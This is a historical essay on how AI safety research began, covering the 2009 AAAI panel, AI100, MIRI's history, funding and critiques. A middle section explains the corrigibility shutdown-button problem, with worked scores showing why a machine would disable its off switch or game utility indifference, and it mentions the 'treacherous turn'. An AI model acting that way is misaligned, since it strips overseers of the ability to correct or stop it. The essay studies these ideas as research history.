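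Later work scattered across different specialties. In MIRI's *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, Spears said that groups at NASA, the research institute SRI and the University of Southern California had built on her research. The NASA group turned to monitoring aircraft controls in flight, SRI moved in a similar direction, and the Southern California group studied how people and agents share decisions. These projects were useful, but none was about machines that might outthink their operators.

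Spears said she changed direction because logical methods are hard to scale up to complex real-world problems. She came to prefer checking systems while they run, and worked on swarms of robots that hold formation by imitating physical forces. Lack of money may not have been the main obstacle. She said that DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and other funders had told her they wanted to support work on safe adaptation, which she called "low-hanging fruit".

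*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives another reason. People usually write a planner's description of the world by hand for one task, and often leave out whatever a side effect would change. A planner with no symbol for a steamroller cannot have a rule about leaving one on the highway. Klassen and colleagues wrote that incomplete goals seemed to be "an overlooked topic" in classical planning, although Weld and Etzioni had worked on them there 28 years earlier.

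Their own remedy is a planner that tries to preserve what others could do before it acted, without needing a list of forbidden changes. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter those squares. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three of the animals' possible goals, but if it stops on the way to clean up some of the oil, it blocks only one. By then, avoiding side effects was also an established problem in machine learning.

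Lack of demand probably also mattered. Few people in the 1990s let software agents act on their files, so few needed protection from them. Etzioni did not regard the paper as a first step toward preventing extinction. In 2014 he argued that AI would empower people rather than exterminate them. In the comments on SeekingEternity's LessWrong post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014), Muehlhauser noted that Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, but that it was not about superintelligence.

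### The presidential panel

Horvitz chaired the AAAI panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs and some of the best-known people in the profession, such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Etzioni, Spears, Tambe and Barbara Grosz, a co-author of the 2006 paper on teams, were also members. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the panel, and neither was Stuart Russell, who had asked in his textbook what would happen if AI succeeded.

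AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence, and to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the long term. It also asked whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave. The members divided into three groups to cover long-term concerns about control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar in California.

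Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes, and the chairs hoped to write a report as clear as theirs. But in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) played down the parallel. They had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The biologists had faced an urgent decision because they had recently learned to modify genetic material and had paused some experiments. AI researchers had nothing comparable to pause, and many found their field's progress disappointingly slow.

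The interim report, published in August 2009, recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable, but the report does not explain why. The closest it comes to a reason is slow progress, which bears on when very capable machines might arrive but does not settle whether people could control them.

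Even so, the panel's members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, as Spears had been doing. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds, so that technical work could show how likely each was and what risks it carried. These were reasonable first questions for a research program, but the panel did not say in its report who should work on them or who would pay.

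The shorter-term recommendations were more specific. The panel called for research on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on handing control back and forth between people and machines. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims, and advised researchers to prepare in advance. It also asked who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unexpected damage.

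In July 2009, six panelists joined the chairs for a one-hour session on the study at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Ten days later the *New York Times* covered the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was nearly the opposite of what most of the panel's members thought. When Muehlhauser later asked Spears about a final report, she had not heard of one.

### A study meant to last a century

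Horvitz thought many of the panel's questions were too large for a single meeting, so in early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year program to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, has a standing committee that appoints a new group every five years to report on how AI is affecting people and society. Sheila McIlraith, who served on the 2009 panel and co-wrote the paper on the leaking truck, now chairs the committee, according to AI100.

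Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, suggested 18 topics. One was loss of control, where he asked directly whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible and what research would reduce the risk. Under another, on safety and autonomy, he cited the panel's review of formal versions of Asimov's laws and said much remained to be done. Two more topics treated fear of intelligent machines as a matter of psychology or public communication, and in one of these he asked whether such anxiety might slow important research. Horvitz expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

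So about a tenth of the original agenda concerned loss of control or the technical work closest to it. The share in the study's first two reports was smaller. The 2016 report looked at daily life in a typical North American city in 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The 2021 report's chapter on the most pressing dangers of AI dealt mainly with matters such as disinformation and discrimination. The third report came out in 2026. According to a summary on the page of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), it covers subjects from battlefield targeting to synthetic media and finds that AI has outrun "both expectations and governance".

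AI100 also led to the AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters, on subjects such as medicine, education and the economy. None is about loss of control, though one covers "responsible AI". The Index and the five-yearly reports help people follow how AI is changing, but they assess research that others do. AI100 has lasted without becoming a research program on safety.

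### Why the two efforts did not combine

Weld and Etzioni had a technical problem to work on but no organization behind them. Their successors could publish at conferences, and at least one newcomer, Nathan Schurr, earned a doctorate on the subject in 2007, but nobody was responsible for keeping the work going when researchers moved on. The AAAI had thousands of members, conferences and a president who cared about the question, but its panel could not agree that loss of control was a problem worth much effort.

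The panel did not supply what the earlier work lacked, even though four of its members had taken part in that work, because hardly anyone connected the work with loss of control. The people who wrote constraints for softbots and rovers were thinking about deleted files and lost data, while the panel associated loss of control with novels, films and Kurzweil. A series of research problems links the two concerns, moving from agents that learn to agents that know about the people around them and then to agents that might resist correction. Gordon had begun work on the first of these problems, but the panel's report did not recommend work on the others.

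Outside warnings may even have made this harder. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had favored careful study but felt no great urgency, and that warnings from outside AI had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Researchers who think the public is frightened for no good reason will naturally put some effort into reassuring people.

Selman added that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. That suggests the profession would have become more interested around 2014 whatever outsiders did. But he is not a wholly independent witness. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, so people from the Singularity Institute's circle were already talking to him by then.

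## The Singularity Institute and its technical agenda

The founders of the Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than people as quickly as possible, not to make AI safe. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that they expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality (MIRI, 2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the early documents, was then 20 years old and largely self-taught.

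Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to safety. It has been open for 26 years, but it did little technical research in the first twelve and has since stopped most of the research it began after that.

### Friendly machines, 2001 to 2008

In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, his first long work on safety. He called an AI "friendly" if its actions were, on the whole, good for humanity, but programmers who try to describe friendliness will get something wrong. As Burden et al. summarize his proposal, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would keep revising its idea of friendliness based on experience.

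Suppose programmers tell a machine to cure diseases, then object when it plans to test drugs on unwilling patients. A machine that takes the instruction as final will treat the objection only as an obstacle, whereas one that takes the instruction as evidence of what the programmers meant will change its plan.

But the machine still needs a rule for interpreting the evidence, and programmers can get that wrong too. Researchers at the institute later made this objection themselves in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which describes a hypothetical machine that tries to satisfy people and learns from experience what satisfies them. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off.

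In 2001 Yudkowsky still intended to build the machine. That July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, which it canceled in 2003. The institute turned to safety gradually. MIRI dates the change to about 2003, but until 2006 the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it helped him start OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence.

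Yudkowsky's next proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), concerned what a powerful machine should try to achieve. In his simplest illustration, you want a diamond that is in box B, but you ask for box A because you wrongly guess that the diamond is there. In a sense, you want box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should similarly work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish to be, and then act where those wishes agree. The proposal was not specific enough for a programmer to start work from. Burden et al. note that he meant it as a philosophy of design and left many questions open, such as how much agreement is enough.

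Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in an academic book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. It described two ways to fail. Builders may choose a goal that turns out to be bad, or they may choose a good goal and build a machine that pursues something else. To illustrate the second, Yudkowsky told a story, possibly apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognize the weather. The chapter clearly described a fault that machine learning researchers now know well, but Yudkowsky had no method for preventing it.

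### Donors, conferences and a web forum

Brian and Sabine Atkins, the other two founders, provided much of the early money. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. It hired Tyler Emerson as director in 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2005.

The move brought the institute closer to donors in the technology industry. That winter, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and he joined the board of advisers in February 2006. He apparently stopped giving to AI safety after 2015, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays had won over, and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 in donations in the winter of 2010–11.

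The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford in May 2006 and continued until 2012. It brought together AI researchers, futurists and investors. Around the 2010 meeting, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel.

Yudkowsky's writing brought in most of the recruits. In his 2003 message he had mentioned plans for a book on rationality, which he hoped would attract talented people. He wrote it as a long series of blog posts on evidence, bias, probability and AI, finished in 2009. In February of that year he started the forum LessWrong. The institute also began inviting visiting fellows for several weeks at a time that year, and many of them had first heard of it through LessWrong. Yudkowsky also wrote a long Harry Potter story about scientific thinking, which at least four of the institute's major 2013 donors named in later surveys as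 an early point of contact.

De Garis had hoped that a Hollywood film would spread his warning. A film might have reached far more people than LessWrong did, but readers whom Yudkowsky persuaded could immediately join the forum and apply for a fellowship.

The institute was still fragile. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, found that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, which was more than Thiel had offered to match. The institute recovered some of the money through the courts and made Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer.

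### Bostrom's institute and *Superintelligence*

Yudkowsky had known Bostrom since they were both on the Extropians mailing list, and the two often corresponded. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom had a doctorate and a post at Oxford. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million. The journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years.

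Bostrom's institute also began with a focus other than AI safety, working mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that might improve memory. It gave more time to AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing.

Bostrom was then writing a book on catastrophic risks of all kinds. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. In it he discussed Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at some length, along with many ideas of his own. Soares and colleagues took the term "treacherous turn" from the book, which describes a machine that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

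The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the danger of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the Singularity Institute. Bostrom was writing about existential risks, including those from machine intelligence, by 2001, so he did not need Yudkowsky to alert him to the subject. But hardly anyone else worked on it for most of the following decade. Without the institute, Bostrom would probably still have written about AI, though perhaps later and with less material to draw on.

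Bostrom's institute grew fast after the book, but it got on badly with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Its staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into their account after the donor and the university had both approved it. The university stopped the institute from hiring in late 2020. Ough also reports complaints about the institute from former staff, one of whom wrote that it had harmed itself badly by being uncooperative. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after 19 years. By then many other groups were working on AI safety, so the research did not depend on the institute.

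### Karnofsky's critique

The Singularity Institute published a good deal before 2012, but very little of it was technical. Exceptions include Yudkowsky's long 2010 paper on decision theory and Daniel Dewey's 2011 design for a machine that learns its goal from observation. The institute describes the years from about 2006 to 2012 as a period of community building. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became its largest funder, dates the start of the institute's full-time technical research to 2013.

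So the institute had no research program of its own until thirteen years after it opened. The machine ethicists had one well before then.

Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had questioned Tallinn in 2011, argued publicly that the institute was not a good use of a donor's money. But he had written in an earlier post on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject.

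Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the institute's work might even make a disaster more likely. He thought it would be extremely dangerous to build a very powerful machine to pursue a supposedly friendly goal, because any mistake in the reasoning behind the goal could be fatal. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A more advanced AI might give advice in the same way without acting on it.

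Karnofsky also criticized the institute as an organization for having few achievements and few endorsements from experts. Some supporters replied that with the future of humanity at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's own representatives did too. They wanted support only if their arguments were strong and the organization was effective.

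Yudkowsky replied that the tool idea did not remove the difficulty. A machine that advises people on very hard problems has to search through plans too complicated for them to check, so a bad plan could harm them even if they carried it out themselves. This answer is good where people cannot judge the advice, but weaker where they can first test a plan on a small scale.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, conceded much of the rest. Karnofsky published Muehlhauser's comment that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes.

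The institute changed after Karnofsky's post. In November 2012 it held its first workshop on logic and probability, and in December it sold the Singularity Summit. It also renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden et al. date the new name to 2012, whereas EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 2013. Timelines Wiki gives January 30, 2013, which is probably right. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do more mathematics and less public outreach. Muehlhauser had started reforming the institute before the post, so the critique does not explain all of the changes, but it gave him a public list of faults to fix.

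### A button that a machine has no reason to disable

At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda. They wanted to know how to build a machine that reliably pursues the goal people give it, how to keep the machine correctable in case that goal is wrong, and how to teach it the right goal. The second problem is the easiest to follow, because MIRI's researchers reduced it to the case of a machine with a shutdown button.

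Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a task and none for shutting down. There is a 50% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button, and the machine loses 1 point if it disables the button. Its expected score is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so a machine that maximizes its expected score will disable the button.

We might try giving the machine points for shutting down. If it gets *s* points, leaving the button alone earns 5 + *s*/2 on average, which is more than 9 once *s* is above 8. At 10, the machine gets the same score whether or not anybody presses the button, so it has no reason to give up a point to disable it. At 12, it does best to press the button itself, since that earns 12 points and waiting earns an average of 11.

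Soares and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Any value between 8 and 10 works in this example, but only because the machine loses many points by disabling the button. If it lost only a tenth of a point, the lower limit would rise from 8 to 9.8. A more capable machine would probably find ways to interfere that lose fewer points, so its designers would have less room for error.

Even a value of exactly 10 leaves problems. If the wire to the button frays, the machine will not give up any points to repair it, because it gets 10 points with or without a working button. The right value can also change. If the machine finds a way to make the task worth 15 points, it gets an average of 12.5 by leaving the button alone and 14 by disabling it.

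Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, had worked on this difficulty five years earlier. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that wanted to survive would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

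Armstrong then joined the MIRI researchers to test a version of this idea in which the value of shutdown automatically adjusts so that it always equals what the machine would expect to get if nobody pressed the button. They wanted the machine to shut down when someone pressed the button, to neither prevent nor cause a press, to ensure that any machine it built would also shut down, and otherwise to get on with its task.

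The adjustment solves the simplest cases but fails on two of these requirements. Suppose the machine writes software to run the cranes on a building site. Making the cranes obey the shutdown button would take a little extra work, which the machine will never do, however dangerous a runaway crane might be. After a shutdown, its score is adjusted to match what it would have earned otherwise, so it loses nothing if the cranes keep moving.

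The second failure is that the machine can still gain by gambling. If a coin toss decides whether it gets 10 points or none, it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the adjustment sets the value of shutdown at 10, and the machine gets 10 points either way instead of an average of 5.

Soares and colleagues argued that a large penalty for tampering with the button would still leave the machine with a reason to look for forms of tampering the penalty did not cover. They compared such a penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop its heating coil from burning the bread. They preferred to design a machine that had no incentive to interfere, but admitted that they did not know how. They also doubted that the final solution would resemble their own method of combining two scores.

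Other people could still build on the paper, because anyone could propose a new formula and check it against the requirements. Mathematicians and philosophers have since proved further results, and in 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind adapted the idea to machines that learn by trial and error. MIRI had presented its paper in January 2015 at a workshop of the AAAI. Six years earlier, the AAAI's panel had doubted that loss of control deserved much effort.

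### Reasoning about oneself and about unproved mathematics

Most of MIRI's agenda was more abstract. One part concerned machines that design their own successors, the subject of Yampolskiy's "grand challenge". A machine might accept a new design only if it could prove that the design was safe. If the new machine will also act on proofs, the old one has to trust those proofs without seeing them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this hard because it implies that a consistent system of mathematics cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. The machine can easily trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

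Another part of the agenda concerned uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. On that assumption, the probability that the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is 7 must be 0 or 1. A machine that cannot calculate the digit should presumably assign a probability of one in ten, but there was no good general theory of such estimates.

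In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements in *Logical Induction*. They treated a probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if a statement is true. Suppose a machine prices the ticket for "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader could profit by selling it those tickets, since only about a tenth would pay out as people calculated the digits. The researchers called a set of prices good if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They described a procedure that always produces such prices in the long run.

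The procedure is far too slow for practical use, but it is a real mathematical result that other researchers could check and build on. MIRI's funders were already asking the separate question of whether it makes AI safer.

### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky now ran, spent months deciding whether to support MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of the institute's best recent results, all on the abstract parts of the agenda. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers, and so did eight outside academics. Dewey, who had become a program officer at the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

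Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to MIRI. At the foundation's request, the selection favored newer staff and left out older work. *Logical Induction*, which MIRI considered its strongest result, was not yet written up, so no outside academic reviewed it. One paper, on getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself, did impress its reviewer. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

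MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. That may be true, but it also means that a bad review would be weak evidence against the work, and newcomers and funders need some way to tell progress from failure.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Part of the grant was a reward for past work, because the foundation knew of hardly anyone else who was writing in depth in 2001 about how to give a machine the right values.

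It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would link them with the institute. It gave no examples, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect was large, the institute discouraged some of the people best placed to work on the subject, even as it helped keep the subject alive.

### Growth and disappointment

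MIRI received more money after *Logical Induction*. Open Philanthropy granted it $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 that winter. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given more than $14.7 million in all. The table combines Open Philanthropy's figures with later ones from MIRI (2025) and those from the two early fundraisers.

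| Year | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gifts from the Atkinses | Three founders |
| 2005–06 | Thiel matches up to $100,000 | Emerson is executive director |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Evans match up to $125,000 | Muehlhauser joins as an intern in April 2011 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million spent | Soares becomes executive director |
| 2016 | $1.8–2 million in expected spending | Soares wants enough money for 9 core and 4–8 supporting researchers |
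| 2020 | $7.7 million spent | The team is at its largest |
| 2022 | $5.4 million spent | MIRI has cut back |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million spent | About seven people work on communications |
| 2026 | About $8 million budgeted | MIRI plans to hire more |

The extra money did not produce the results MIRI wanted. In 2016 it started a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, but scaled it back a year later, when two of the main researchers left and another took leave. From 2017 it put most of its effort into new work that involved much more engineering, and in 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default.

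MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and announced a cut in this research. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares explained that he had hoped to find a practical basis for AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent, the method engineers use to train modern neural networks. The project had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

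The admission was unusually frank, but because MIRI had kept the work private, other researchers could not find the mistakes or save the useful parts. Joy had also held back his book of prescriptions. Some of MIRI's theoretical work remained public, including a 2018 series by Garrabrant and Abram Demski on the difficulties a machine faces when it is part of the world it reasons about.

### From research to a proposed halt

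In 2023 MIRI made policy and public argument its main priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's articles had been better than it expected. At a US Senate forum that year, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told senators that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment, and that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving it was human extinction.

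Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart thought research was still what the institute did best, and wanted more experiments and technical work on safety standards. A reader of the announcement questioned the pessimism behind it. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, which would make their failure weak evidence that the problem is too hard. Another reader, commenting on a newsletter from MIRI (2024), wondered whether an institute that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence needed a new name.

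In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's policy researchers compared several possible futures and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then agree to halt it. Their position is close to Joy's relinquishment, but unlike Joy, MIRI pays people to work out the details. They have drafted an international agreement and study how inspectors could monitor the chips AI companies use.

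In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Despite the attention, MIRI's first fundraiser in six years fell short of its $6 million goal. It raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes most of his grants. But even without the fundraiser, MIRI had expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, more than a year's spending.

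By late 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos and a news service called AI StopWatch. It was also welcoming calls for a possible slowdown from AI company leaders and more than a thousand employees. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

The field no longer depends on MIRI for money, jobs or research problems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with helping to draw them into the field, but most of the work now takes place at AI companies and newer nonprofits. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Most of these newcomers study neural networks trained by gradient descent,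 the approach Soares had hoped to avoid. MIRI thinks most of the field's work is irrelevant or assumes away the hardest parts of the problem.

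## Why some efforts lasted and others did not

The table compares six efforts on the five questions from the opening section, with dates where the timing matters.

| Effort | A problem others could work on | Full-time work | Steady money | Recruits | A place to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | No | No | No, though he was rich | No | Magazines and newspapers |
| Rees | Not in his book; some at Cambridge after 2012 | At Cambridge, after 2012 | From Tallinn at first | Through the Cambridge center | Yes |
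| De Garis | Not on safety | Only on building brains | Only for building brains | Not for safety | Yes |
| AI profession (1994 and 2009) | Yes, in 1994 | No | No | A few | Yes |
| Machine ethicists | Yes, from about 2000 | Unclear | Some grants | Through universities | Yes |
| Singularity Institute | Hardly any before 2010; several by 2013 | From 2000 | Small gifts at first; large grants from 2016 | A few from 2009 | Its own website; LessWrong from 2009 |

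The institute's prospects looked poor in 2005. Yudkowsky was working full time on donations from a few supporters, but he had not yet described a problem that people outside the institute could work on. The machine ethicists already had a symposium and a government grant, so they looked more likely to last. They did last, although they worked on a different danger.

### Fame, money, skill and a problem to solve

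Joy had far more fame and money than anyone at the institute, so a lack of either cannot be the whole explanation. His fame did not change policy on nanotechnology, which he had singled out as a threat. The historian McCray (2005) recounts in *Will Small be Beautiful?* that Joy's essay appeared while the US Congress was considering a large nanotechnology program, whose supporters worried about the effect of such warnings. McCray found no direct evidence that the essay influenced the debate, and Congress funded the program.

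The amount of research in a field does not always match its funding. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of data on the field's growth, interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) got about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from its roughly $1 million in grants. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because AI companies pay for much of the research. In AI governance, funding outpaced publications.

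Technical skill doesn't explain the difference either, as de Garis's case shows. Nor does having a well-defined problem, since Weld and Etzioni had one. Academics had already studied many of the problems MIRI worked on. In the institute's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Game theorists had asked since the 1960s how an agent should cooperate with others like itself. Muehlhauser cited Pynadath and Tambe, who had answered Weld and Etzioni's call, on how to keep a machine from acting with full autonomy before people can trust it.

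Muehlhauser thought people made more progress when they had the danger in mind. Otherwise, he said, they could work all day on something very close to the institute's concerns without producing anything useful to it. He had an interest in saying so, because the institute was asking donors to fund researchers who kept the danger in mind. But his view fits what happened after 1994, when capable people solved their immediate problems and moved on to aircraft controls and robot swarms.

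Among these efforts, only the institute held both that people might lose control of intelligent machines and that research could prevent it. Joy and de Garis feared the machines but did not expect research to make them safe. Weld, Etzioni and the machine ethicists trusted research to make machines safe, but they were studying machines less intelligent than people. Rees worried more about engineered germs, and most of the AAAI panel doubted that loss of control was likely.

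These beliefs were not enough on their own. Bill Hibbard held both in 2005, when he argued that people could choose the motives of superintelligent machines. But he was one computer scientist with a rejected paper and no organization that could hire anyone he convinced. The institute could hire people, at least on a small scale.

MIRI has since lost hope that the research will succeed in time, so the earlier belief that it could may have been wrong. That belief was still useful, because few people will spend years on a problem they consider hopeless.

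The institute worked on AI full time, though much of that work wasn't research. From 2000 to 2004 it was essentially just Yudkowsky, according to Muehlhauser's review, and it later spent years mostly on outreach. But throughout that time, someone there was always paid to think about what intelligent machines might do. Joy and Rees had other careers, which limited the time they could spend on the dangers they wrote about.

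### A theory of intellectual movements

Sociologists have studied why some groups manage to change what scholars work on. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) drew on both successful and failed cases. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program or a set of ideas against resistance from other scholars. When Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI's website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, 2014), Frickel called it largely a mistake to think that the best new ideas drive science. He argued that the winning ideas are those whose champions build networks and alliances.

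*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that people regarded AI safety as science fiction or pseudoscience in its early days. Weld and Etzioni's successors met much less resistance. Ordinary conferences accepted their papers, so they had little reason to build their own institutions, and nothing kept them working together when their interests changed.

Of Frickel and Gross's four general claims, the one about status fits the institute worst. They expected a movement to be more likely when high-status scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas of their time. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, explains that breaking with the mainstream puts a scholar's reputation at risk, and that established scholars have the freedom and resources to take that risk. Yudkowsky had no academic standing when he helped found the institute, while Wiener and Good, who were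 established scholars, had voiced much the same worry decades earlier without starting a movement.

One explanation is that Yudkowsky had no professional reputation to lose. A young professor who announced in 2001 that AI might kill everyone would have risked tenure, but Yudkowsky was not seeking tenure. Eminent people could also say so with little risk, but they had other attractive work. Joy went into clean energy, and Rees led the Royal Society.

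Another possibility is that the movement began later. By mid-2014, MIRI (2014) planned to leave most public outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, all of whom had far more standing than it did. The large grants came after that. If we date the movement from those years, high-status scholars did help start it, and MIRI's earlier work came before it. In any case, Frickel and Gross were describing what makes a movement more likely, so one exception doesn't refute them.

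They also argued that movements do better when they have access to jobs, money, prestige and places to publish. This fits the institute's small size before 2015. It doesn't explain why Joy and Rees, who could have obtained most of these things, did not use them for research on AI. Resources seem to help people who are already trying to build something.

They also claimed that a movement needs places where its members can spend time with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments. The machine ethicists had departments, while the institute had a web forum and a fellowship, both aimed at young people. According to *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, the institute wanted people who were open to radical ideas and "not yet entrenched in careers and status games". One commenter on *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation)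 wondered why it was drawing on amateurs instead of people from Google, Intel or IBM.

For a long time the results were poor. In the discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a reader complained that several years of Yudkowsky's blogging had apparently not produced even one full-time researcher for the institute. At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

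That year, however, the institute held five workshops for a total of 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three were university faculty at the rank of assistant professor or above. Nate Soares got in by working through several textbooks on a reading list the institute had published in March, and two years later he was running the institute. The institute had gained readers and donors through LessWrong well before it gained researchers that way, and those donors helped pay for the workshops.

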